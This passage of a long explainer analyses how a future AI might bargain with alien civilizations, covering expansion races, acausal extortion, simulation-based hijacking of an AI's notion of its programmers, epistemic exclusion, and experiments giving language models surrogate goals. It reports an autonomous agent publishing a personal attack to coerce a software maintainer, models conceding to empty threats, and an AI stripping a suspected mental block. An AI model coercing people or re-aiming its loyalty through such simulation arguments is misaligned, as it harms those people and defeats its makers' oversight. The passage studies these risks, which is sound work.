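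It is reasonable for B to keep a small reserve in case Bostrom is right, but not to defer fully, because B would then be handing control of its conduct to the first stranger who claimed to speak for the cosmos. B is in a better position to question such a claim if it is about as strong as the stranger, and B's strength at the border depends partly on how fast it has expanded.

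## Expanding fast to gain a stronger position

A civilization with more resources can expect to do better in a war, so it can ask for more in a settlement. In the dispute over 100 galaxies, a war would leave 80 for the winner. Suppose B, the AI from Earth, has grown until its chance of winning is 60% instead of 50%. War is now worth 48 galaxies to B and 32 to A. Peace still saves 20 galaxies, and if the two sides share those equally, B gets 58 and A gets 42. Each percentage point added to B's chance of winning adds 0.8 galaxies to its share of the settlement.

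### From territory to bargaining power

Economists who model conflict often assume that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources both sides bring to the fight. B then needs one and a half times A's resources to win 60% of the time. With twice A's resources, B would win two thirds of the time and could expect to settle for about 63 galaxies. With ten times A's resources, it could expect about 83.

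However, only resources that can reach the battlefield in time count. In the earlier example of two civilizations that meet after 500 million years, help from B's home galaxy would take another 500 million years to reach the border. A civilization of 30 million galaxies and one of 100,000 might have about the same number of galaxies within ten million light-years of their border, and local strength would probably decide a local war. The larger one could lose that war and keep nearly all its galaxies, which may make its threats easier to believe, but its advantage at the border would be smaller than its advantage in total size.

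Territory might also bring influence over the norms of a cosmic host if the host allocates votes by available energy, which Bostrom thinks is possible. But he also mentions a scheme that gives more votes to civilizations with certain kinds of preferences, and under that scheme a preference for grabbing territory could reduce B's influence.

### Travel speed and starting date

B can end up with more territory by traveling faster or by setting off sooner. These two advantages are very different in size, as a simple model shows. Put the two home galaxies a distance *D* apart in space that isn't expanding. B travels at speed *v*<sub>1</sub> and A at speed *v*<sub>2</sub>, and B sets off later than A by a time *T*. While B waits, A covers a distance of *v*<sub>2</sub>*T*. The two then close the remaining gap together, and B covers a share of it in proportion to its speed. By the time they meet,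 B has reached

*v*<sub>1</sub>(*D* − *v*<sub>2</sub>*T*) / (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose the home galaxies are a billion light-years apart and both civilizations travel at almost the speed of light. If they leave at the same time, each covers 500 million light-years before they meet. If B leaves a century late, it loses 50 light-years, which is one ten-millionth of that distance and a tiny fraction of the width of a galaxy.

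Speed matters far more. If B travels at 0.5 times the speed of light and A at 0.9 times, B gets about 36% of the line between them instead of 50%. The table shows how much less B gets than if it had left on time at 0.9 times the speed of light, as A does.

| B's departure and speed | Distance B loses (light-years) |
|---|---|
| A century late, 0.9 of lightspeed | 45 |
| 10,000 years late, 0.9 of lightspeed | 4,500 |
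| A million years late, 0.9 of lightspeed | 450,000 |
| On time, 0.89 of lightspeed | 2.8 million |
| On time, 0.5 of lightspeed | 143 million |

B would have to leave about 317 million years late to lose as much territory as it loses by traveling at half the speed of light. It could make up for a century's delay by traveling about 50 meters per second faster than 270,000 kilometers per second. If another century of engineering improves the ships at all, B probably gets more territory by waiting for it.

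Looking only along the line between the two home galaxies understates how much a slower civilization loses. In open space, a faster civilization also spreads around a slower one and eventually encloses it, whereas two equally fast neighbors each keep open space behind them. Stops also reduce the average speed of expansion. If a ship takes 2.8 million years to reach the next galaxy at 0.9 of lightspeed, and its descendants then spend 300,000 years preparing the next launch, the expansion averages only about 0.81 of lightspeed.

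Luck will probably matter more than any choice about when to start expanding. Two civilizations that arise independently could easily set off 100 million years apart. If both travel at nearly lightspeed, that gap moves their meeting point by 50 million light-years.

The model leaves out the expansion of space. If ships keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies around them, expansion stretches both sides' journeys alike, so they still divide the line in proportion to their speeds. But expansion limits how far anyone can get. Light leaving today can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years, and that radius shrinks by one light-year every year. Waiting a century therefore puts about one part in 55 million of the reachable volume out of reach forever. Traveling at half the speed of light halves the radius, which puts seven eighths of the volume out of reach.

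The starting date would matter more if the rival were much closer. If A's home is only 1,000 light-years away and both travel at nearly lightspeed, B loses a tenth of its half of the line by starting a century late. If A is 100 light-years away, B loses everything with the same delay, because A arrives as B is getting ready to leave. But a century matters this much only if two civilizations in the same galaxy set off at almost the same time. At a distance of 1,000 light-years, whichever starts more than 1,000 years ahead takes the whole line anyway. If A's starting date could fall anywhere within a period of 100 million years around B's, the chance that it falls within 1,000 years of B's is about one in 50,000.

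The model also assumes that each side keeps whatever it reaches first, which depends on how hard it is to take territory by force.

### Arguments for building AI sooner

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé argues that the possibility of alien AI is a reason to develop AI faster on Earth. He reasons that if AI here is following a typical course, any advanced civilization we meet will probably also be an AI, perhaps with a head start of millions of years.

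He gives two reasons to expect such an AI to be dangerous. One is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. No civilization can be sure what another intends or how quickly its technology will improve, so the safest course is to hide and to destroy anyone it discovers. The other is competition for finite resources. Even a peaceful civilization may colonize its surroundings in self-defense, before a less peaceful one does.

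Naudé concludes that humanity will need advanced AI to detect and resist such a threat, and that holding AI back may come at "an eventual existential price". He argues in a footnote that advanced AI would give humanity at least a small chance against an alien AI that may otherwise eventually wipe it out. His position is the opposite of current calls to slow AI development. He also wants economic growth to continue until humanity can expand into the galaxy, and compares failing to get that far with the collapse of Easter Island, whose people lost the ability to build ocean-going canoes.

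That is a reason to have advanced AI at some point, but it gives little reason to have it a century sooner. If the aliens are three million years ahead, a century closes one thirty-thousandth of the gap. And if their attack is equally likely to come at any time in the next 500 million years, the chance of an attack in any given century is one in five million. Having defenses a century earlier helps only if the attack comes in that century and the defenses work. Hurrying is therefore a good precaution only if it adds less than one in five million to the risk that humans lose control of their own AI. Naudé himself writes that nobody has solved the alignment problem.

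Life has visibly altered Earth's atmosphere for hundreds of millions of years, so a hostile power nearby has had plenty of time to act. This answers the objection that the danger is greatest now because Earth's radio signals have recently made it conspicuous. Only a civilization within several dozen light-years could have first noticed Earth by those signals and replied by now.

The game theory behind the dark forest also depends on strong assumptions. In the version Naudé presents, aliens who hear from Earth can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike always destroys Earth, has no downside for the attacker and makes it slightly safer, while a friendly reply brings the aliens no benefit. If the aliens don't strike, Earth may strike them later. The game leaves out trade and retaliation, so striking is unsurprisingly the best choice.

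Suppose instead that the aliens value leaving Earth alone at 0, a successful strike at 0.1, and a failed strike, which provokes retaliation, at -1. Striking is then the better choice only if it succeeds more than 91% of the time. An article in Nautilus warns that neighboring civilizations might also see the aggression and join the battle against the attacker.

Naudé acknowledges that both of his reasons may project human habits onto AIs, which might prefer to collaborate or to avoid one another. He also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the civilization with the most resources completely pre-empts the other, and infers that civilizations may delay expanding until their technology is good enough. Delaying fits the arithmetic of speed better than his advice to hurry.

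Bostrom worries about delay for a different reason. He thinks a cosmic host may want humanity to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence could work out the host's norms and act on them, and a cooperative one could be a useful trading partner. He regards a century more or less as negligible on an astronomical timescale, though he allows that decades could matter if the host cares about people alive now. He tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that significantly raise the chance that humanity *never* builds superintelligence.

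He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead over its competitors voluntarily stops to check its safety mechanisms. That pause is self-limiting because the competitors will catch up. In the other, world leaders impose a global moratorium on running advanced AI. This pause is more likely to become permanent, because opinion may harden and the enforcement agencies may grow stronger while it lasts.

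This reasoning holds despite the arithmetic because it doesn't depend on the date. At nearly lightspeed and a distance of a billion light-years, one extra percentage point of risk that B never sets off reduces the territory it gains on average by as much as leaving ten million years late. But an extra percentage point of risk that B pursues something its makers consider worthless is an equal loss to them. Bostrom finds it unclear whether a later superintelligence would have a character more to the host's liking. He adds that the host may prefer humanity to solve alignment first, as long as waiting doesn't significantly raise the risk of permanent failure and the resulting AI is friendly enough to the host. The case against delay therefore applies to pauses that might never end and gives no reason to save a few years.

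### Whether attack or defense is easier

Suppose B's probes have reached 65 of the 100 disputed galaxies first. If defending a galaxy is much easier than taking one, A can't gain by attacking, and B keeps all 65. But if attacking is easy, B's early arrival gives it little advantage. The two sides would then bargain based on their chances in a war, and if they are equally strong, an even split leaves B with 50.

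When defense is easy, arriving first is more valuable because B can keep the territory it reaches, but B can't use that territory to extract much from A. When attack is easy, a large territory gives B more bargaining power, but B may lose that territory to a surprise attack, and its neighbors have more reason to strike before B grows.

Between galaxies, known physics seems to favor the defender. An attacker in the nearest large galaxy would see its target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and a laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam would come without warning and could destroy a planet, since planets follow predictable paths. But a civilization can spread out and keep moving, and 80,000 Hours' *War in space* compares trying to hit one that moves at random to looking for a needle in a haystack the size of a galaxy. If a habitat changes its velocity by just one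 kilometer per second right after the moment the attacker sees, it could be anywhere within about 17 light-years of its predicted position when the beam arrives.

A projectile can correct its aim on the way, but it travels slower than light. At 90% of the speed of light, it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can make it miss by blinding its sensors and pushing it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. An invasion fleet also has to slow down before it arrives, which is hard to hide, and then fight an enemy whose industry is nearby.

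There are several reasons to doubt that defenders would have the advantage. At 99.99% of lightspeed, the projectile's warning time drops to 250 years, and the defender may miss the launch altogether. The structures that collect the most energy from a star can't dodge, so a civilization may have to collect less energy to stay safe. Physics might also permit weapons that destroy territory without capturing it. One candidate is vacuum decay, a bubble of altered physics that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. An attacker with a much larger industrial base might also overwhelm the defenses.

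The balance between attack and defense also changes with distance. Sandberg, interviewed in *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, thinks war is unlikely at some scales but not at others. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. Greater distance gives a target time to move away, although better interstellar travel might make each solar system easy to reach again. He thinks defense clearly has the advantage at the largest scales, because the expansion of space eventually carries the parties out of each other's reach and would make even vacuum decay only a local disaster.

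Analysts disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even in Earth orbit, where they can study real hardware. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects favor attackers. Townsend (2020) expects the balance to shift towards defense as more satellite constellations are launched. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about predicting which side would have the advantage in a war between galaxies.

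At the border between two expanding civilizations, most galaxies would have a clear first owner with time to prepare. A few would receive both sides' probes at nearly the same time, and the two sides would then fight at much closer range, where attack and defense are more evenly matched. Suppose this happens when the arrivals are less than 100,000 years apart, roughly the time light takes to cross a large galaxy. If the probes travel at nearly lightspeed, such galaxies lie in a layer about 100,000 light-years thick. If galaxies are spaced 2.5 million light-years apart, only about one border galaxy in 25 is in this layer. Bargaining over territory would then mostly concern these few galaxies, unless the attackers have a large advantage.

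If defense is that easy, B has a good reason to build fast ships but almost no reason to launch them a century earlier.

### What a race would select for

Racing to expand can change the AI that ends up at the border. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that some values lead to more expansion than others, so we should expect those values to be more common among the civilizations that control the most. This selection could happen between civilizations or among factions within one.

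Competition between civilizations may only weakly favor those that value expansion for its own sake. Resources are useful for almost any goal, so a civilization that cares about flourishing lives can colonize first and decide later what to build. The post cites Carl Shulman's argument that "Eudaimonians", who want rich and happy lives, would expand nearly as eagerly as "Locusts", who only want to expand. A commenter adds that if even a mildly expansionist civilization can travel at close to the speed of light, a greedier one can hardly go faster.

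Within a civilization, much smaller differences could be decisive. Suppose two groups of B's colonists set off in the same direction, moving 2.5 million light-years at a time. At each stop, one group spends 1,000 years preparing the next launch, while the other spends 1,100 because it also checks that its copies still have their original values. After 200 stops, the careful group is 20,000 years behind. If all of B's colonists were that careful, B would lose only about 9,000 light-years out of 500 million to A. But when only one group is careful, the other group reaches every galaxy on the route first and takes it.

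The post quotes Robin Hanson's 1998 description of this process. He expected colonists at the leading edge, far from the origin, to value mainly whatever keeps them there. The machines that eventually meet A would be descended from the ones that skipped the checks. Even if B's makers had carefully installed a surrogate goal or a willingness to compromise, the race for bargaining power might have eliminated it.

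Hanson's prediction assumes that nobody has property rights in new territory. B's makers could assign destinations before anyone leaves, and if the colonists respect those claims, they gain nothing by skipping the checks. The makers could also make B's values permanent before it expands, but that would make their mistakes permanent too. The thesis is close to a truism, and its author is unsure how strong the effect would be. But even a weak effect can matter at the frontier, where arriving slightly earlier can be enough to win a whole galaxy.

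Some good values may also be a handicap in themselves. Another commenter on the thesis imagines that civilizations can only reach mature technology by running computations that suffer. Those that refused would fall behind those that didn't care. Carlsmith addressed the general problem in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He wanted to find ways good values might be inherently disadvantaged against "locust-like" values, held by agents that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible.

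A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave perhaps an 80% chance that defense has the advantage in space, and estimated from this that leaving the locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the value. Easy defense would help a slower, kinder civilization keep what it has, but would not recover the galaxies that locusts reach first. If B expands at half of lightspeed and its rival at 0.9, B loses 14% of the line without a fight. The 20% estimate therefore looks too low if good values make a civilization much slower, and about right if they only delay its departure.

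### How a racer looks to others

Fast expansion may also frighten neighboring civilizations. Naudé cites a warning by Baum and colleagues (2011) that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expansive civilization, because aliens might attack before it grows into a threat. He endorses this advice and radio silence, but also wants humanity to acquire the means to expand. It would be hard to expand and stay hidden for long. If B sets off from a billion light-years away at 0.9 of lightspeed, the light from its first colonies reaches A's home about 110 million years before B's ships could get there. A would have ample time to build weapons or bind itself to a demand.

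However, if almost every civilization expands quickly, whether out of greed or fear, A may learn little from B's speed. It would learn more from what B does with the territory. B could travel as fast as possible and still leave some galaxies untouched for others, which would distinguish it from a locust. B could choose how much to give up in this way.

B might also be wrong to think that the territory ahead is empty. In the grabby-aliens model, quiet civilizations stay at home, but a civilization could also expand and hide. Sandberg thinks a well-organized advanced civilization could hide very well. It would have a military reason to do so, since a population scattered among moving habitats, with no bright centers of industry, is hard to hit as well as hard to see from a distance. A civilization that B fails to see may therefore be well prepared for war.

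Suppose such a power would destroy a newcomer that advanced at 0.9 of lightspeed but tolerate one that advanced at half of lightspeed and asked before settling. Against A, B gets half of the line by traveling fast and 36% by traveling slowly. Traveling fast is better on average only if the chance that the quiet power exists is below about 29%. Leaving a century earlier gains B so little that it isn't worth even a one-in-ten-million chance of provoking such a power.

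The survival of life on Earth suggests that any quiet power nearby tolerates living planets. It is much weaker evidence of how that power would treat an expanding civilization, because none has ever set out from Earth. More telescopes may not help, since B would be looking for someone who doesn't want to be found. B could take such a power into account only by reasoning about what a hidden civilization would want, and some people think an AI is safer if it never reasons about such minds.

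## Whether the AI should reason about distant civilizations at all

The best-known advice against thinking about alien minds comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory. In *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, he recommends that an AI not model civilizations that might contain superintelligences unless its makers are extremely confident that it is robust and shares their values. He is writing mainly about the first advanced AIs, which would carry out limited tasks for people. No known task requires such an AI to think about distant superintelligences, so he suggests designing it never to think about aliens.

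Bostrom wants almost the opposite, a superintelligence that works out what the cosmic host prefers and acts on those preferences. The two proposals are partly compatible, because an AI could avoid the subject early in its development and reason about it later.

### How a prediction could do harm

One way to predict another mind is to simulate it. If B, the AI from Earth, simulates a hostile superintelligence in enough detail, B is running a hostile superintelligence inside itself, and that superintelligence might find a way to influence the rest of B.

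Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the page that he found this concern unconvincing. He argued that an AI with that much computing power will already be making its own decisions about how to think. It then needs to judge its own robustness accurately, a problem its makers have to solve anyway. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind an AI deliberately given goals that keep it from using most of its abilities. A simulated mind without such limits could be dangerous even if it were smaller than the AI containing it. This reply is fair but applies only to detailed simulation. B can predict that a stranger will defend its home galaxy without reproducing the stranger's thoughts.

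Detailed simulations could also harm the beings in them. If B forecasts an alien society by simulating 1,000 possible histories of a world with ten billion inhabitants, and those inhabitants are conscious, the forecast contains ten trillion lives, some of them presumably miserable. This is usually called *mindcrime*. An AI could commit it out of curiosity, even if no alien is hostile, and nobody has a reliable test for which computations are conscious.

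A companion page, *Probable environment hacking*, describes a less obvious danger. Suppose B's makers build it to do what its programmers want, and it identifies the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate many AIs just like B. If B thinks it is probably one of them, it will conclude that the simulator really causes those keystrokes, and the simulator can then influence what B takes its instructions to be. The simulator might find this worthwhile if a modest amount of computing gained it control over everything B would otherwise own. It would do even better if B merely expected the simulations and nobody ever ran them, since B's own prediction directly causes the harm.

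How suspicious B should be depends on which of two rules it uses, the same two that produced different results in Cook's work on grabby aliens. Suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is running a million exact copies of it. Under the self-indication assumption, which favors worlds with many observers in B's situation, B should be 99.99% sure that it is a copy. Under the self-sampling assumption, if B compares itself only with AIs that have exactly its experiences, the figure stays at about 1%. Philosophers haven't settled which rule is right, and B's loyalty to its makers could depend on which one it uses.

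Threats can work through prediction too. Suppose A is too far away to contact B, but B predicts that A will do something terrible unless B changes its behavior. B might then comply. A gains only if B makes this prediction, because B can't concede to A if it never thinks about A. A policy of refusing to concede would protect B equally well, but B would have to keep to it while thinking about what A might do.

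A serious weakness of these threats is that A would rather have B believe the threat than spend resources carrying it out, so B has little reason to believe it unless B knows A extremely well. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky says that nobody on Earth knows enough to become a target of such blackmail, even if they tried. A commenter agrees that the threats probably don't work on humans but worries about what will happen once advanced AI exists.

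A capable AI might still get its predictions wrong. *What can we say about the cosmic host* warns that very different civilizations may have different decision theories and background assumptions, which would make modeling them unreliable. Poor models make cooperation at a distance less valuable, since B would do favors for partners who don't reciprocate. B would also still be vulnerable to threats, because it could obey a threatener that doesn't exist.

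### What an ignorant AI would miss

An AI that never considers other civilizations can't look for policies that would benefit both sides, including the cooperation without contact that ECL recommends. Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) argues that people fear this kind of reasoning mostly because they imagine a deal with one particular, possibly vicious, counterpart. In the usual story, two civilizations simulate each other, and each simulation contains another, without end. Critch thinks written arguments take much less computation than these simulations, and he cites Payor's lemma, a result in logic.

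To see how it works, let *x* be the statement that both civilizations respect each other's borders, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Each side adopts the policy of respecting borders if it can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. Together the two policies guarantee that

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*

If *x* is provable, so is the weaker statement □*x* → *x*, and the policies then make *x* true. This argument establishes □*x* → *x*, and both sides can follow it. Both have therefore proved what their policies require, so both respect the border without having simulated anyone.

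But each side has to know that the other has adopted such a policy, and B can't know this about aliens it has never observed. Critch's broader proposal is to ask which norms a great many civilizations would accept, as moral philosophers already roughly do. His leading candidate is respect for boundaries, such as getting a planet's consent before visiting it. He also expects the norms to allow newcomers time to work them out, since probably everyone would prefer that. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, asked in the comments why civilizations would settle on norms instead of merging their goals into one. He added that if most of them are AIs built by accident, it is even harder to say what they would agree on.

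Critch believes that no powerful hazard in this area survives "clear and circumspect reasoning". That is somewhat reassuring for careful reasoners, but Yudkowsky's advice is for AIs whose makers don't yet know how carefully their AIs reason.

Ignorance would also remove a possible restraint on a bad AI. An AI that seized power might spare humans if it suspected it was in a simulation and someone would reward it for mercy. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and defends it against Nate Soares, who had argued that decision theory won't save us. But such an AI might also respond to imagined simulators who want something worse, and its makers can't easily prevent that while keeping the restraint.

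The need to prepare for physical contact is a weaker reason to start early than one might expect. In the earlier example of two civilizations that meet after 500 million years, B would still have 167 million years to prepare if it began to think about aliens only when it first saw A's colonies. The warning shrinks as the ships get faster, but it remains long by human standards:

| Speed of both civilizations | Time between first sight and meeting |
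|---|---|
| 0.5 of lightspeed | 167 million years |
| 0.9 of lightspeed | 26 million years |
| 0.99 of lightspeed | 2.5 million years |

B would get no such warning of a civilization that hides. It would also need to recognize an alien colony, so a design that excluded the whole concept of aliens would be dangerous at the frontier.

### Predicting what aliens value

*The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues that people should study this question now. It starts from estimates by Hanson and Cook that an expanding humanity will eventually meet other expanding civilizations, and that aliens will settle our region if humanity doesn't. The aliens' values would then affect whether a meeting leads to cooperation or conflict. For example, if they care more about suffering than our AI does, a conflict that causes a great deal of suffering is less likely. Their values also affect how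 bad it would be if they took humanity's place, and whether humanity should specialize in some good they would neglect.

The post claims that the work is feasible because predicting aliens' values seems no harder than modeling how fast they spread, which researchers already do. Biologists and psychologists have also written about how evolution might shape minds elsewhere.

One commenter replied that the question has no practical importance unless we already live in an alien sphere of influence, because a superintelligence descended from humans will be the one to meet the aliens, and by definition it will be better than we are at inferring what they value. The commenter also recommended *Xenology*, a large work from the 1970s by Robert Freitas, partly because it shows how much ideas about aliens change with the times. Freitas shared the optimism of the early searches for alien signals, whereas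 people now tend to imagine aggressively expanding superintelligences. Neither picture is based on observations of aliens.

The reply is convincing about how to behave when meeting aliens, but it doesn't cover decisions that people make before any superintelligence exists, such as how to rank the risk of human extinction against other problems. Suppose aliens would settle 60% of the space that humanity would otherwise have used. If their use of it is half as good as ours by human standards, extinction loses 70% of the value at stake. If their use is harmful, and half as bad as ours is good, extinction loses 130%. Alien values therefore matter to the ranking, though in this example they change the loss by less than a factor of two. Humans can do this research themselves, and rough answers are enough, so it doesn't justify setting an early AI to work on detailed models of alien minds.

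### Waiting until the system is trustworthy

We could postpone the AI's reasoning about distant civilizations instead of banning it permanently or starting it now. Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent. Later actors will know much more about which values exist elsewhere, and they will decide what to do with the universe.

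Finnveden also points out that an agent can lose power by learning too much too soon. Under evidential decision theory, an agent can influence only what it hasn't yet learned. In the earlier example, two copies can each take $1 or give the other $2. If one copy learns the other's choice before making its own, its choice is no longer evidence about the other's, so it takes the dollar. If the other copy foresees this, it also takes the dollar, and each ends up with $1 instead of $2. An AI that has waited can always start thinking later, but nobody can undo such a discovery.

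But waiting doesn't make B immune to threats. A distant civilization that predicts B well can foresee that B will eventually consider it, and may aim its threat at that later B. Waiting helps only if the later B handles such threats better. Shared values alone wouldn't ensure this, because an AI could want exactly what its makers want and still fall for a bad argument about simulations. A comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* recommends AIs whose philosophical competence keeps pace with their other abilities, which seems closer to what B would need. B's makers would have to judge that competence without real aliens to test it on.

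The pause would also have to cover irrevocable commitments. If B stops thinking about strangers but still binds itself to a demand, it risks the kind of war that *The Commitment Races problem* warns of. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* expects an aligned superintelligence to work out a solution "before we run any big simulations". This is plausible only if somebody makes sure that the solution comes before the simulations.

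### Whether a capable reasoner can stay ignorant

It may be hard to keep a capable AI from thinking about aliens. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, discusses how to stop an AI from modeling some part of reality, and reports that nobody had investigated how to do this in a way the AI would want to preserve. Excluding a single fact is difficult because it can often be inferred from others. To keep an excellent mathematician from learning whether 333 is prime, someone would have to stop it from multiplying 3 by 111 and from noticing that the digits add up to 9. Similarly, an AI that tries to predict everything except the contents of your basement may build something that serves as a model of the basement without being labeled as one.

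The topic of aliens is at least as hard to isolate. An AI that studies the origin of life or asks why the sky looks empty will soon ask who else might exist. Today's language models already go further, since they rank the interests of a cosmic host when the tests in *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* ask them to. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that even a limited superintelligence would be drawn to the subject, and that if it discovered a mental block, it might remove it for fear that an alien had put it there. The post supports this with a single imagined case, and its author admits to having no idea how to build the proposed alternative, an AI that resists alien influence.

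B may not need to be completely ignorant of aliens. Yudkowsky notes that a practical exclusion only needs to be good enough for its purpose. B could know that aliens probably exist and estimate when it might meet them, without simulating any alien mind in detail or ever changing its goals because of what an imagined alien wants. *Probable environment hacking* suggests similar safeguards, such as alarms that go off when an AI begins to imagine distant minds plotting against it. The AI's makers could also tie important instructions to a direct physical input, which no belief about simulators can alter. These limits look more achievable than ignorance, and they address most of the feared mechanisms, since those depend on detailed models or on goals that shift with B's beliefs.

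### Policies that need no model of a particular alien

Several of the bargaining policies would still work under such limits. To choose a policy on threats, B's makers need a rough idea of how many strangers threaten only when they expect to gain by it, but they don't need to model any particular stranger. With a surrogate goal, B needs to know even less about strangers, because it is the threatener who has to understand B.

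Two sides that replace a real war with a simulated one have to predict how each other's forces would fight, and those forces may include minds. A faithful simulation could contain a hostile superintelligence, and it could cause real suffering. A and B would at least be in contact by then, so they could inspect the simulation together and agree to leave out anything that might be conscious, though this would make it somewhat less accurate.

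B's human makers can choose a surrogate goal or a policy on threats before B runs. They can think about aliens fairly safely because, by Yudkowsky's argument, humans know too little to be worth blackmailing. If training can give an AI such a policy, B would start out with a policy on aliens without having had to imagine any.

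## Whether these dispositions can be built into AI systems

Researchers have begun trying to give some of these dispositions to language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Their test cases involve restaurant owners and imaginary worlds rather than aliens, but the experiments can show whether a method changes how a model responds to a threat. It is harder to tell whether the change would last in a far more capable successor that can rewrite itself.

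### How models respond to threats by default

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models respond to threats before they are given a surrogate goal. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in, while others gave in even to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones.

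The team suspects that this comes from the models' training text, which probably contains very few pointless threats. If a character demands $100 and threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves of bread otherwise, the victim probably has some reason to fear the threat. A model trained to predict text would therefore predict that the victim pays.

This habit would be disastrous for B, the AI from Earth. In the earlier example, where A would lose 5 galaxies by carrying out its threat, threatening B was worthwhile only if B gave in more than a third of the time. But A would lose almost nothing by carrying out a threat to bake bread, so if B sometimes gives in to such threats, nearly anyone can gain by making them.

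For the main experiment, the team gave the models about a page of instructions to act rationally on the user's behalf, ignore silly or empty threats, and always give in to highly effective ones. This made the models' responses more varied. The experiment needed that variation because a model that never gives in treats all threats alike and passes automatically. The concession rates therefore partly reflect these instructions. If a page of text can change how a model responds to threats, its default response was probably not a very stable disposition.

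Models are already good at ordinary negotiation. *PieArena* (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation training. It also found that models differ in how much they deceive and in the reputation they earn, and that the deals they reach don't reveal these differences. A would care about deception and reputation when deciding whether to trust B, but neither shows how a model responds to a threat.

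AI agents can also apply pressure themselves. Anthropic (2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into accepting it. One incident doesn't show how common this behavior is, but it does show that makers who want B to withstand extortion also need to check that B doesn't extort others.

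### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld's team chose burning money as the surrogate. If one person threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about a user's business, and another threatens to burn $100 of their own money, the model should be equally likely to give in to either. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. Each scenario has one version with an ordinary threat, one with a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount, and one with a pointless threat.

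The simplest of the four methods is a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one. Another method splits the task into three steps, which one of the scenarios illustrates. In that scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who runs a restaurant, to pay for a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant. Suppose the rumors would cost the restaurant $1,000, and ScamCo instead threatens to burn $1,000 of its own money.

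1. **Detection.** The model goes through a checklist. Is anyone making a coercive threat? Does it involve burning banknotes? Do the notes belong to the threatener? Here every answer is yes.
2. **Translation.** In a new conversation, the model rewrites the scenario so that ScamCo makes the ordinary threat, to spend $1,000 on spreading rumors.
3. **Response.** In a third conversation, the model reads only the rewritten scenario and decides whether David should pay.

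If the first two steps work, a model that tells David to pay in 12 of 20 runs when ScamCo threatens to spread rumors should tell him to pay about as often when ScamCo threatens to burn money. The conversations are separate because a model that knew about the burning might realize that David would lose nothing by refusing.

The next method uses the same three steps but improves the translator by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The last method fine-tunes the model to handle surrogate threats directly. In the best version, the team collected the model's own answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats, so it learned to respond to a threat to burn money with reasoning about rumors. Training the model on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model.

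All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 and took place in April 2024, two years before the paper came out. The other models the paper discusses, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations behind the systems Anthropic tested for misbehavior in summer 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

The team scored each method by comparing how often the model gave in to an ordinary threat before the change with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the results. On this scale, an error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning had the lowest error, the three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt had a much higher error. The ranking was the same across models, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many of the threats that the three-step method gave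 answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should also not change how the model behaves when there is no threat. The team wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed the model's choices.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change when nobody makes a threat |
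|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

When the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, the simple prompt changed its choices by more than 10 points. The prompt also greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed those scores or the response to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step method is the best overall.

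B's makers could tolerate an error of three percentage points if they knew its direction. Suppose B gives in to real threats 50% of the time and to surrogate threats 47% of the time. A gains 2.5 galaxies on average from a real threat but only 2.05 from a surrogate threat, so it chooses the real one. The makers could fix this by choosing a surrogate threat that uses up 4.1 of A's galaxies instead of 5.

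But an average can hide a large error in a single case. The score would also be about 0.001 if the model matched perfectly in 100 scenarios and missed by 32 points in the remaining one, and a threatener would have a strong reason to search for that scenario.

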